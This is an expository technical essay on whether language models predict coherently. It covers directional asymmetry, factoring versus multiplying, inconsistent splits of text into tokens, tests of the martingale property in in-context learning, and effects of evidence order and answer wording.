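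Luo and colleagues criticize how Papadopoulos and colleagues, who did include the token, handled tokenization. The usual tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text in its normal order, which might favor forward models. To check this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the Greek and French text letter by letter, trained a new tokenizer on it and repeated the experiment. The models that read in the natural direction kept almost exactly the same advantage. Luo and colleagues object that a new tokenizer produces different tokens, so the theorem no longer applies.

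This is not a problem for the check. Its forward and backward models were both trained on the new tokens, so the theorem still applies to them. It would be a problem if the two models had used different tokenizers. The main experiment also used a single tokenizer for both directions. Luo and colleagues found a forward advantage under their stricter rules too, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the cause.

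### Multiplying is easier than factoring

If a text contains the same information in both directions but a model's loss differs between them, the information must be easier for the network to use in one direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues show how this can happen with prime numbers. They trained models on 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product with its digits reversed. The primes and their product determine each other, so an ideal predictor has a total loss of about 17.6 nats per string in either direction.

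| Part of the string | Ideal, forward | Model, forward | Ideal, backward | Model, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.6 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.6 | 22.2 | 17.6 | 30.0 |

The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and partly learned to multiply. The backward model learned to divide, since it had almost no loss on the smaller prime once it had seen the product and the larger one. But it barely learned to factor. Seeing the product reduced its loss on the larger prime by less than one bit. It also had trouble recognizing which numbers are products of two such primes, which added another 4 nats to its loss.

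Luo and colleagues say that this experiment reversed the logic of the task, not the tokens. They seem to have misread it, because Papadopoulos and colleagues describe reading the same strings backward. The size of the numbers is a better reason for caution, since an ordinary computer can factor them instantly by trying every possible prime. The general difficulty of factoring matters only for much longer numbers, so the experiment shows what one modest network learned to do.

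Ordinary sentences don't contain hidden factoring problems, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also study simpler rules on strings of bits. Suppose four bits x₁ to x₄ determine four others, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, y₃ = x₂ ⊕ x₃, y₄ = x₃ ⊕ x₄

In the forward direction, each bit depends on at most two others, but in the backward direction, x₄ = y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ y₃ ⊕ y₄, which depends on all four y bits. The reverse of a simple rule is usually more complicated, and in experiments, networks learned the simpler rules faster.

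One proposed explanation for why text is easier to predict forward than backward is that people learn language from one another by listening forward. On this account, a new usage spreads only if it is simple in that direction, and it is then usually more complicated in reverse. Networks trained on an artificial language of this kind adapted slightly better to small changes made in the forward direction when they read forward. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the history of a real language, and it doesn't explain why the difference between directions is over three times as large in French as in English.

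### Program length and time limits

Solomonoff induction has no such difficulty, because it puts no limit on computing time. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Reversing a text adds only a short fixed instruction to its program, so K is the same for a text and its reversal up to a constant. For two pieces of text, the product rule's counterpart is the symmetry of information:

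K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1)

Here x* is the shortest program for x, K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x*, and O(1) is an error that stays below some fixed number of bits, whatever the texts. Since the pair can also start with y,

K(x) + K(y | x*) = K(y) + K(x | y*) + O(1)

Let x be a pair of random 500-bit primes and y their product. Describing x takes a little under 1,000 bits, and a short program can then compute y by multiplying. Describing y also takes a little under 1,000 bits, and a short program can then recover x by factoring, though it may have to run for longer than the age of the universe.

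With a time limit, the forward and backward descriptions can differ in length. No known method factors such a product quickly on an ordinary computer, so the backward description must include a hint. Giving one factor in full takes nearly 500 bits, which makes the backward description about 50% longer than the forward one. Shorter hints may work, but they can't be very short if factoring is hard. If 20 bits were always enough, anyone could factor the product by trying all roughly one million possible hints.

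The same reasoning applies to any function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. A predictor with unlimited time would therefore assign a text the same probability in both directions, but even an excellent predictor with limited time may not. Papadopoulos and colleagues point to a 2020 theory called V-information, which counts only the information that a given class of predictors can extract. Under this definition, the amount of information can differ between the two directions even when the Shannon information is the same.

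### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

A left-to-right model makes one prediction for each position, so its predictions always multiply to a proper distribution. A masked model can predict the same word from many different sets of visible words, and these predictions need not be consistent with a single joint distribution.

Suppose a text has two words. The first is "strong" or "heavy", the second is "tea" or "rain", and a masked model makes these predictions:

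| Visible | Prediction for the hidden word |
|---|---|
| ___ tea | strong 0.9, heavy 0.1 |
| ___ rain | strong 0.2, heavy 0.8 |
| strong ___ | tea 0.8, rain 0.2 |
| heavy ___ | tea 0.2, rain 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1 and looks reasonable. If a joint distribution lay behind them, each row would give the ratio between the probabilities of two complete texts:

- "strong tea" is 9 times as probable as "heavy tea".
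- "heavy tea" is 1/4 as probable as "heavy rain".
- "heavy rain" is 4 times as probable as "strong rain".
- "strong rain" is 1/4 as probable as "strong tea".

The chain begins and ends with "strong tea", so the four ratios should multiply to 1. They multiply to 9 × 1/4 × 4 × 1/4 = 2.25, so no joint distribution fits all four rows.

The contradiction affects the text that such a model writes. Suppose someone generates two-word phrases by repeatedly hiding and refilling each word in turn. In the long run, "strong tea" appears 50% of the time just after the first word is refilled, but 47% of the time just after the second is refilled.

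Luo and colleagues note that masked models such as BERT treat both directions symmetrically by design, but aren't trained to assign probabilities to whole texts, since they predict each hidden token separately. BERT shows that a model can use context from both directions and still make inconsistent predictions. Training on every order of prediction, as Kitouni and colleagues did, pushes the predictions toward agreement because the same true distribution would minimize the loss for every order, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in a finite network.

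### One text, many splits

Left-to-right models have a related problem, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Most of these models use byte-pair encoding, a tokenizer that starts from single characters and merges neighboring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. The rules come from repeatedly merging the most frequent pair in a sample of text. They give every text one canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary also contains the smaller pieces, which make other splits possible.

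Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* The tokenizer of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, splits the word "Tokens" into Tok|ens, but Tok|en|s spells it too. The probability that the model writes this word is the sum over all the ways of spelling it:

P("Tokens") = P(Tok) P(ens | Tok) + P(Tok) P(en | Tok) P(s | Tok, en) + …

There are 52 terms. The usual practice is to calculate only the canonical one and report it as the probability of the text.

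If one scores every possible text by its canonical token sequence alone, the probabilities add up to less than 1. The softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, so noncanonical sequences also have some probability, which this practice leaves out. The loss estimates in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* imply that the canonical sequences have a total probability of only about 0.38 under Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters.

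This missing probability is a real failure of prediction, because noncanonical sequences never occur in the training data. An ideal predictor would soon infer that the text follows the merging rules and give almost no probability to sequences that break them.

### Why nobody calculates the exact sum

The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. The abstract of the paper by Geh and colleagues, for example, can be split in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways using Llama 2's vocabulary. Summing the probabilities of all the splits can be done efficiently for models in which each token depends only on the one before it, but Geh and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for language models in general. It is therefore at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

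Their proof turns a puzzle into a text. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. The text has one "abc" for each variable and then one "d" for each condition, and the vocabulary consists of a, ab, bc, c and d. Each "abc" has two splits, a|bc for true and ab|c for false, so a split of the whole text assigns a value to every variable. The researchers define a model that gives each "d" a high probability only if these values meet its condition. They design the model so that the number of assignments that meet every condition can be calculated from the text's total probability over all splits. Anyone who could calculate that total quickly could therefore count the solutions quickly.

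The proof uses an artificial model. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every model, unless these counting problems are easier than mathematicians believe, but it does not rule out good approximations for real models.

### How much probability the other splits hold

Researchers estimate the sum over splits by importance sampling. They draw splits at random from a convenient distribution Q and average P(split)/Q(split). *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) used this method on a model trained on news. Including other splits lowered the model's perplexity most on abstracts of scientific papers, by 1.9%, from about 179 to 176 per word. This reduced the log loss by only about 0.4%.

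Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). In most cases, including the other ways to split a text into tokens improved the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the text's probability) by no more than 0.5%.

| Text | Model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
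| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| Python code | BLOOM | 0.56% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |

Long, rare words seem to cause much of the difference. The sampling method chose the canonical split more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, but less than half the time for "temnospondyls", a group of extinct amphibians. Geh and colleagues found that Gemma, a Google model, gave tongue|less a probability of 52%, compared with 47% for the canonical split of "tongueless".

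A small percentage change in a text's log-probability can change its probability by a large factor. On Wikipedia, summing over all the ways to split the text into tokens gave an improvement of 0.005 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters, this adds up to 5 bits, so the sum is about 32 times the probability of the canonical split. But for short texts, Geh and colleagues found the two practically equal.

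Canonical sequences can have a total probability of only 0.38 even though most words almost always get their canonical split, because one deviation anywhere makes the whole sequence noncanonical. If each token had a 0.2% chance of starting a deviation, only 37% of 500-token sequences would have none. Most of the model-generated noncanonical sequences that Geh and colleagues examined contained code or languages other than English, so few will appear in a test on English prose.

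These estimates may be somewhat too low. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) calculated a lower bound on the total probability of noncanonical splits by adding up the probabilities of 1,000 different ones, starting with those that divide just one canonical token in two. Importance sampling with the same number of samples gave a result below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task. It tends to draw the same splits repeatedly and miss others that matter. But Pohl and colleagues used the sampling method of Geh and colleagues, not that of Chirkova and colleagues, who had checked theirs against exact sums for short sentences. Pohl and colleagues also agree that the canonical split usually holds most of a text's probability.

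### Do models understand the other splits?

A predictor that treats every split of an answer into tokens as the same answer should rank multiple-choice options the same way whichever split it scores. Pohl and colleagues tested this by choosing answers using the probability of the canonical split alone, then using the estimated total probability of all the other splits. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy on a set of school science questions was 93.4% with the canonical split and 81.1% with the others. On medical questions, it was 67.9% with the canonical split and 51.9% with the others. Even splits that the model never saw in training therefore carry a lot of information about the right answer, though less than the canonical split does in Gemma. For the two Llama 2 models, the other splits did better than the canonical one on the medical questions, by 2 to 4 percentage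 points.

Geh and colleagues report that summing a text's probability over its possible splits can give more accurate answers than using the canonical split alone. An estimate of this sum raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and test, usually by 1 or 2 percentage points. Llama 2, for example, rose from 44.1% to 45.4% on questions about social situations. But each test had only 1,000 questions, so differences this small could be chance. The gains also appeared only when the estimate used a limited number of samples, a number the researchers tuned on other questions. With more samples, the estimate approaches the true sum and gives nearly the same answers as the canonical split. Any real gain therefore came from weighting the splits differently, not from a more accurate value for the model's own probability.

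### Two corrections

Two papers from 2025 repair the mismatch between tokens and text in opposite ways. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* assigns zero probability to noncanonical token sequences. One version divides the probability of each canonical sequence by the total probability of all canonical sequences. If that total is 0.38, each becomes about 2.6 times as probable, which lowers the log loss by 1.4 bits on every text. A Bayesian who learned that the sequence was canonical would make the same update. Scoring a text this way is easy, but generating one is slow because the model may have to discard many noncanonical drafts.

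A version that needs less computation excludes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities. This changes the relative probabilities of canonical sequences, but the paper proves that neither version can increase the expected loss. On Wikipedia articles, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 248.2 bits per text to 246.8 with the first version and 245.8 with the second.

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, keep all the sequences and add up their probabilities. They are mainly concerned with a fault that appears when a prompt ends in the middle of a token. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token for " one" a probability of 0.98. If the user also types the space, the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005. In the training data, the space is nearly always part of the next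 word's token, so a separate space followed by "one" is very rare.

A predictor of characters could not behave this way, because the product rule requires

P(" one" | prompt) = P(space | prompt) × P("one" | prompt and space)

The left side is at least 0.98 and no probability exceeds 1, so the last factor must be at least 0.98 too. GPT-2's distribution over tokens is coherent here. The error comes from converting the prompt into one particular token sequence when the user has specified only its characters.

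The remedy is to consider every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token extends past the prompt's end, and weight each by its probability. For the prompt "Hello, worl", one sequence, Hello|,| world, has 98% of the weight, so the next letter is almost certainly "d". The standard method splits off the final "l" and leads GPT-2 to write "worlwide". A complete list of such sequences could be exponentially long, but Vieira and colleagues found that following only the most probable ones gave accurate predictions for four recent models. They also found that scoring text by its characters noticeably reduced the number of bits needed to encode it.

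## Does the order of the evidence change the prediction?

A perfect predictor gives a text the same probability whichever direction it reads the text in. Putting the same facts in a different order makes a different text, which can have a different probability, but sometimes the order carries no information. If someone shuffles patient records before pasting them into a prompt, the shuffle should not affect a prediction about the next patient.

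### Fifty coin flips

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 15 of 50 flips, and nobody knows its bias θ, the probability of heads. A predictor with a uniform prior starts out treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given θ, any particular sequence of 15 heads and 35 tails has probability θ¹⁵(1 − θ)³⁵. Averaging over the prior gives

P(sequence) = ∫ θ¹⁵(1 − θ)³⁵ dθ = 15! × 35! / 51!

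The formula contains the number of heads but not their positions. With one more head at the end, the probability becomes 16! × 35! / 52!. Dividing this by the first result gives the probability that flip 51 is heads, which is 16/52, or about 0.31, whatever the order of the first 50 flips.

If nobody reveals flips 51 to 99, the prediction for flip 100 is also 16/52. This follows from exchangeability alone. Let D stand for the 50 observed flips, H for heads and T for tails. Then

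P(D, flip 52 is H) = P(D, H, H) + P(D, T, H) = P(D, H, H) + P(D, H, T) = P(D, flip 51 is H)

The middle step swaps flips 51 and 52 in the last term, which exchangeability allows. Dividing by P(D) shows that both flips have the same probability of heads given the data, and the same swap works for flips 51 and 100. This equality is called the martingale property. A martingale is a changing quantity whose expected next value always equals its current one, and here that quantity is the forecast for the next flip.

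### What a model gets right automatically

Any autoregressive model satisfies part of this requirement. Suppose a model generates flips 51 to 99 many times, and each time we record its prediction for flip 100. In the long run, the average of these predictions equals the model's probability of heads on flip 100 given only D. The law of total probability guarantees this.

The real test is whether flip 100 has the same probability as flip 51. Imagine a model that gives heads a probability of 0.31 on flip 51 and 0.40 on flip 52, whatever happens on flip 51. Its average prediction for flip 52 is 0.31 × 0.40 + 0.69 × 0.40 = 0.40, so it obeys the law of total probability but fails the test. The ideal predictor gives heads 17/53 on flip 52 if flip 51 is heads and 16/53 if it is tails, and these average to

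(16/52 × 17/53) + (36/52 × 16/53) = 16/52

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* that the martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. For example, a rule might start with a 1/2 probability of heads and move its forecast a quarter of the way toward each result. By the rule's own probabilities, the moves up and down cancel on average, so it has the martingale property. But its forecast is 15/32 after heads then tails, and 17/32 after tails then heads. A full test therefore also has to shuffle the observed data.

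### Tests on coins, numbers and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. Their motivating example is a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, the company's answer may depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

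Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one distribution, listed some observations and let the model continue the list. There were three kinds of data:

- Coin flips, written as 1 and 0, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1.
- Numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- Written patient records for an invented disease, which affected 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without.

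For coins and numbers, the models saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and wrote 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the observed list. Falck and colleagues then calculated three statistics:

- T₁ is the average of the first half of the continuations minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero, and a drift upward makes it negative.
- T₂ multiplies each value by the difference between the next value and one several steps later, then averages the products. It should also be close to zero. A model that tends to write 0 right after 1 could pass T₁ and fail T₂.
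- T₃ is the spread between continuations, measured for coins by the interquartile range of the share of 1s. A predictor that is sure of the coin's bias writes continuations with similar shares.

They compared T₁ and T₂ with the range that a Bayesian predictor with a vague prior would produce 95% of the time.

With 50 observed coin flips and continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within this range, with the main exception being GPT-4 for coins with a 30% or 50% chance of a 1. Violations became more common with continuations of 100 flips. When the researchers gave the open models 100 flips and had them write 1,000 more, the drift was even worse, and the share of 1s kept rising.

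The models did worse on numbers, which took several tokens each. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 further values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean should predict a variance above 1, since the uncertainty about the mean adds to it. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

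The models' uncertainty also shrank at the wrong rate. In a standard Bayesian model of a coin, four times as much data roughly halves the uncertainty about its bias. T₃ fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

Long continuations are a hard test for any approximate predictor. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem, and they discarded outlying continuations and mostly avoided very long ones. Occasional errors are also a poor explanation for a steady rise in the share of 1s.

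They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. But the results rule out only reasonable Bayesian predictors that treat the draws as independent, as described in the prompt. A predictor of human text might not assume independence, because people who invent coin flips tend to alternate too often. That could explain some failures on T₂, but hardly the growing share of 1s. The models are also old, and fine-tuning the small GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some of the tests.

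### Does averaging over orders rescue the Bayesian view?

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025) argues that models predict almost as well as a Bayesian when their predictions are averaged over many orders of the same data. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean loss of the separate orders. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 with one order and 0.4 with another. The two losses are 2.32 and 1.32 bits, with a mean of 1.82. The averaged probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.74 bits, so using one of the two orders at random adds 0.08 bits on average.

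On coin flips, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, were close to those of the Bayesian rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was 0.011 bits after 4 flips and 0.002 bits after 256. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. Averaging helped more when questions came with unordered passages of evidence, where it lowered the loss relative to a single order by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

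Chlon and colleagues attribute the effect of order to position encoding, the part of a transformer that tells it where each token is. When they restarted Qwen's position count at the beginning of each example, the variance of its predictions across orders fell 21-fold, while its log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. The same change raised the loss much more, from 0.12 to 0.66, in a task where the first example carried special meaning.

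They also trained small transformers on coin flips and found that order had no effect without position encoding. But these models pooled their information in a way that ignores order, so their design guaranteed this result. An ordinary autoregressive transformer also gets some information about order from the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones. As evidence that this matters, *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, strongly favored the beginning of the list when recalling it. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, did not.

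Averaging over orders doesn't answer the original objection. Falck and colleagues had already shuffled the observed data before generating each continuation in their tests of the martingale property, and the models drifted anyway. To see why shuffling can't fix this, suppose a model's probability of heads rises by 0.001 with every flip it reads, whatever the result. Every order of the first 50 flips leads to the same prediction, so averaging changes nothing, but the model's probability of heads is still 0.049 higher on flip 100 than on flip 51.

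The first version of the paper by Chlon and colleagues overlooked this possibility because it treated the martingale property as equivalent to order-invariance. The rewritten version accepts that the violations rule out exact Bayesian inference, and claims only that models incur little more log loss than a Bayesian predictor. The evidence supports this claim fairly well for predictions of the next observation, except on questions with unordered evidence, but it doesn't address the drift in predictions for later observations.

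### Bad priors or bad updating?

A model can also mispredict coin flips because it starts with a poor prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked open models to complete 50 variants of phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favored heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including example flips in the prompt improved predictions more than stating the bias did. As few as three flips made a clear difference, but even 100 did not fully correct the predictions.

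Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update roughly as Bayes' theorem requires and that most of their errors come from bad priors. A bad prior is a minor fault by the standard of coherence, since it doesn't make the prediction depend on the order of the evidence and its influence fades as evidence accumulates. Suppose a prior is equivalent to ten imaginary flips, seven of them heads. After 15 heads in 50 real flips, the predicted probability of heads is 22/60, or 0.37, compared with 0.31 for a uniform prior. After 150 heads in 500 flips, the predictions are 0.31 and 0.30.

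But their most detailed test found an effect of order. The models read 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not fit their predictions well. A rule that gradually forgets old flips fit much better:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads

tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

The prediction is the heads count divided by the sum of both counts. If γ is 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule. If γ is smaller, the latest flip has a weight of about 1 − γ in the prediction, however many flips came before it.

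| Model | Best-fitting γ | Long-run weight of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |

These weights make the prediction depend heavily on the order of the flips. With γ at 0.88 and both counts starting at 1, the rule gives heads a probability of about 85% if the 15 heads come at the end of the 50 flips, and about 1% if they come at the beginning. The ideal predictor for a coin with a fixed bias gives 31% in both cases. The forgetting rule also has the martingale property, because it moves the forecast part of the way toward each result, so T₁ and T₂ could not detect it.

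However, the coin's bias did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian who considered that possible would also give more weight to recent flips. The fitted values don't show how much a model would discount older flips if the prompt said the bias was fixed. The experiment therefore only partly supports the conclusion about priors, because the models learned sensibly from the flips but did not treat them as exchangeable.

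### Asking the same question repeatedly

Most people don't ask chatbots about coin flips. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions about common sense, school science and general knowledge. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one conversation, writing one letter per line. Before each answer, the researchers recorded the exact probability the model assigned to each option. If the martingale property holds, these probabilities should stay the same on average as the list of answers grows.

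On a common-sense question, Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues tested two ways to reduce this drift on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using 50 questions. One was to start the list of answers with "seed" answers, which the model had given independently when asked the question in the normal way. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

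The table shows how often Llama's preferred answer was right. For repeated answers without fine-tuning, the preferred answer is the most common one over a long list, and the accuracy is averaged over many lists.

| Method | General knowledge | School science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, in the normal way | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers with five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
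| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it reaches only after several answers. This is hard to accept because the table shows that, without seeds, the settled belief was much less accurate than a single direct answer. A program could also achieve this stability without reading the question. If it copies one of its own earlier answers at random, the expected share of each answer equals its current share, so it has the martingale property.

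The fine-tuned model with seeds was better calibrated than the original model asked once. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.16 on general knowledge, from 0.13 to 0.08 on science and from 0.11 to 0.07 on common sense. Seeds without fine-tuning widened the gap on common sense from 0.11 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property makes a model's predictions consistent over time but doesn't make them well calibrated.

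### Shuffling examples and evidence

Researchers knew before these tests that order could affect in-context learning. According to Falck and colleagues, a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues found that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could move a model's text-classification accuracy from near the best known to chance.

The effect is smaller in newer models, but it hasn't gone away. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each task they took ten sets of examples, put each set in ten random orders and measured accuracy on 500 questions. On average, changing the order of the examples produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from choosing different examples.

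| Model | Different order | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten orders typically beats the worst by about 6. Some of this gap could be noise if a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. But orders that did well on one set of questions also did well on new questions from the same dataset, so the effect is at least partly systematic. Li and colleagues also found that the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. A good order therefore seems to be specific to the model and task, rather than reflecting a general principle such as putting easy examples first.

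An ideal predictor that knew the order of the evidence was random would give the same answer for any order. Two studies show that order can affect language models' predictions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with neutral material in the other places. In four of the model setups it tested, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the evidence changed the stated probability more when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same observations in several orders and found that its final predictions could differ, while a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating curves, always ended in the same state.

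In the first of these studies, early evidence had more influence, whereas Gupta and colleagues' models gave more weight to the latest coin flips. Because order effects can go in either direction, a simple correction could not remove them.

### Shuffling premises

Logical conclusions don't depend on the order of the premises, so reasoning problems are a strict test of whether order affects a model's answers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which performance dropped by more than 30% when the premises no longer followed the order of the proof.

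Newer reasoning models remain sensitive to order on some problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked four models whether any assignment of true and false values could satisfy a list of conditions. Shuffling the conditions significantly changed performance on every type of puzzle, and improved it on one type. Shuffling may have helped there by breaking up chains of related conditions that misled the models in the original order.

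Order mattered much less when a model only had to find the answer in a finished chain of reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of these chains and had models extract the final answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.9%, and OLMo-3.1-32B's stayed at 78%. When the researchers scrambled all the words in the chain, GPT-OSS-120B still got 62% right. Extracting an answer is easier than reasoning from shuffled premises, because the chain already contains most of the reasoning.

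A model can give the same answer for every order of the evidence even if its internal activations differ between orders. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). The study put each problem's rules in 50 orders and measured how clearly the models' activations distinguished them. More accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86, though on the hardest version the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for model size. The link may exist because a model has to keep track of where each rule is to use it. Tests of order-invariance should therefore examine a model's answers, since differences in its activations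 may be harmless.

### When order is evidence

A Bayesian predictor's predictions should depend on the order of the evidence whenever its hypotheses make some orders more probable than others. Suppose the 50 coin flips begin with 35 tails and end with 15 heads. If the coin has a fixed bias, this order is no more probable than any other with 15 heads. But someone might have swapped the coin for another at an unknown point. Suppose both coins have unknown biases with uniform priors, and the swap is equally likely after any of the first 49 flips. Then this sequence is about four billion times as probable with a swap as without one.

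Even a predictor that initially gave a swap a one-in-a-million chance would now be almost certain that one had happened. It would give heads about a 94% chance on flip 51, instead of 31%. A predictor that ignored the order of the flips would miss the swap.

In stories, order often indicates cause. "Sam touched the switch. The lights went out" suggests that Sam turned them off, while "The lights went out. Sam touched the switch" suggests that Sam was trying to turn them back on. *DIMSUM* (2025) points out that reordering clauses can change what most readers conclude and whom a pronoun refers to. Some shuffled word problems may therefore mean something different from the originals, and a different answer to those isn't a failure. The same applies to an argument in which "therefore" or "this" refers back to the previous sentence. Chlon and colleagues exclude chronologies and step-by-step reasoning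 from their averaging method because shuffling these would change the task.

Order also affects people's answers when it logically shouldn't. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that reversing the order of a problem's premises often stops people from committing a fallacy, and finds that it also significantly reduced fallacies in most of the language models tested. A perfect predictor of human answers would reproduce this effect, as it would the conflicting answers to the river survey, but a chatbot asked which conclusion follows from the premises should not.

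## Does the wording of a question change the probability of the answer?

The axioms of probability don't require an ideal predictor to give an answer the same probability when a question is reworded, because two wordings of the same question are still different prompts. Whether a reasonable predictor should ignore the difference depends on what the wording reveals about the answer. Measured differences also depend on how the researcher turns a model's output into an answer.

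### One answer, several names

Suppose someone asks a model for the most populous nation in North America, and the model gives these probabilities to the text that comes next:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 |
| USA | 0.18 |
| United States of America | 0.12 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.01 |
| Canada | 0.30 |
| Mexico | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The four names for the United States have a total probability of 0.55, but each of them is less probable than "Canada". A researcher who takes the most probable string as the model's answer will mark that answer wrong.

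Different names for the same answer compete for probability, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. It is worse in multiple-choice tests, which list only one name for the right answer. The paper reports that GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

People use all these names, so a perfect predictor of text would also divide its probability among them, and this division is not an error. Additivity requires a sum over all the strings that express an answer, so it is a mistake to treat the probability of one string as the probability of the answer.

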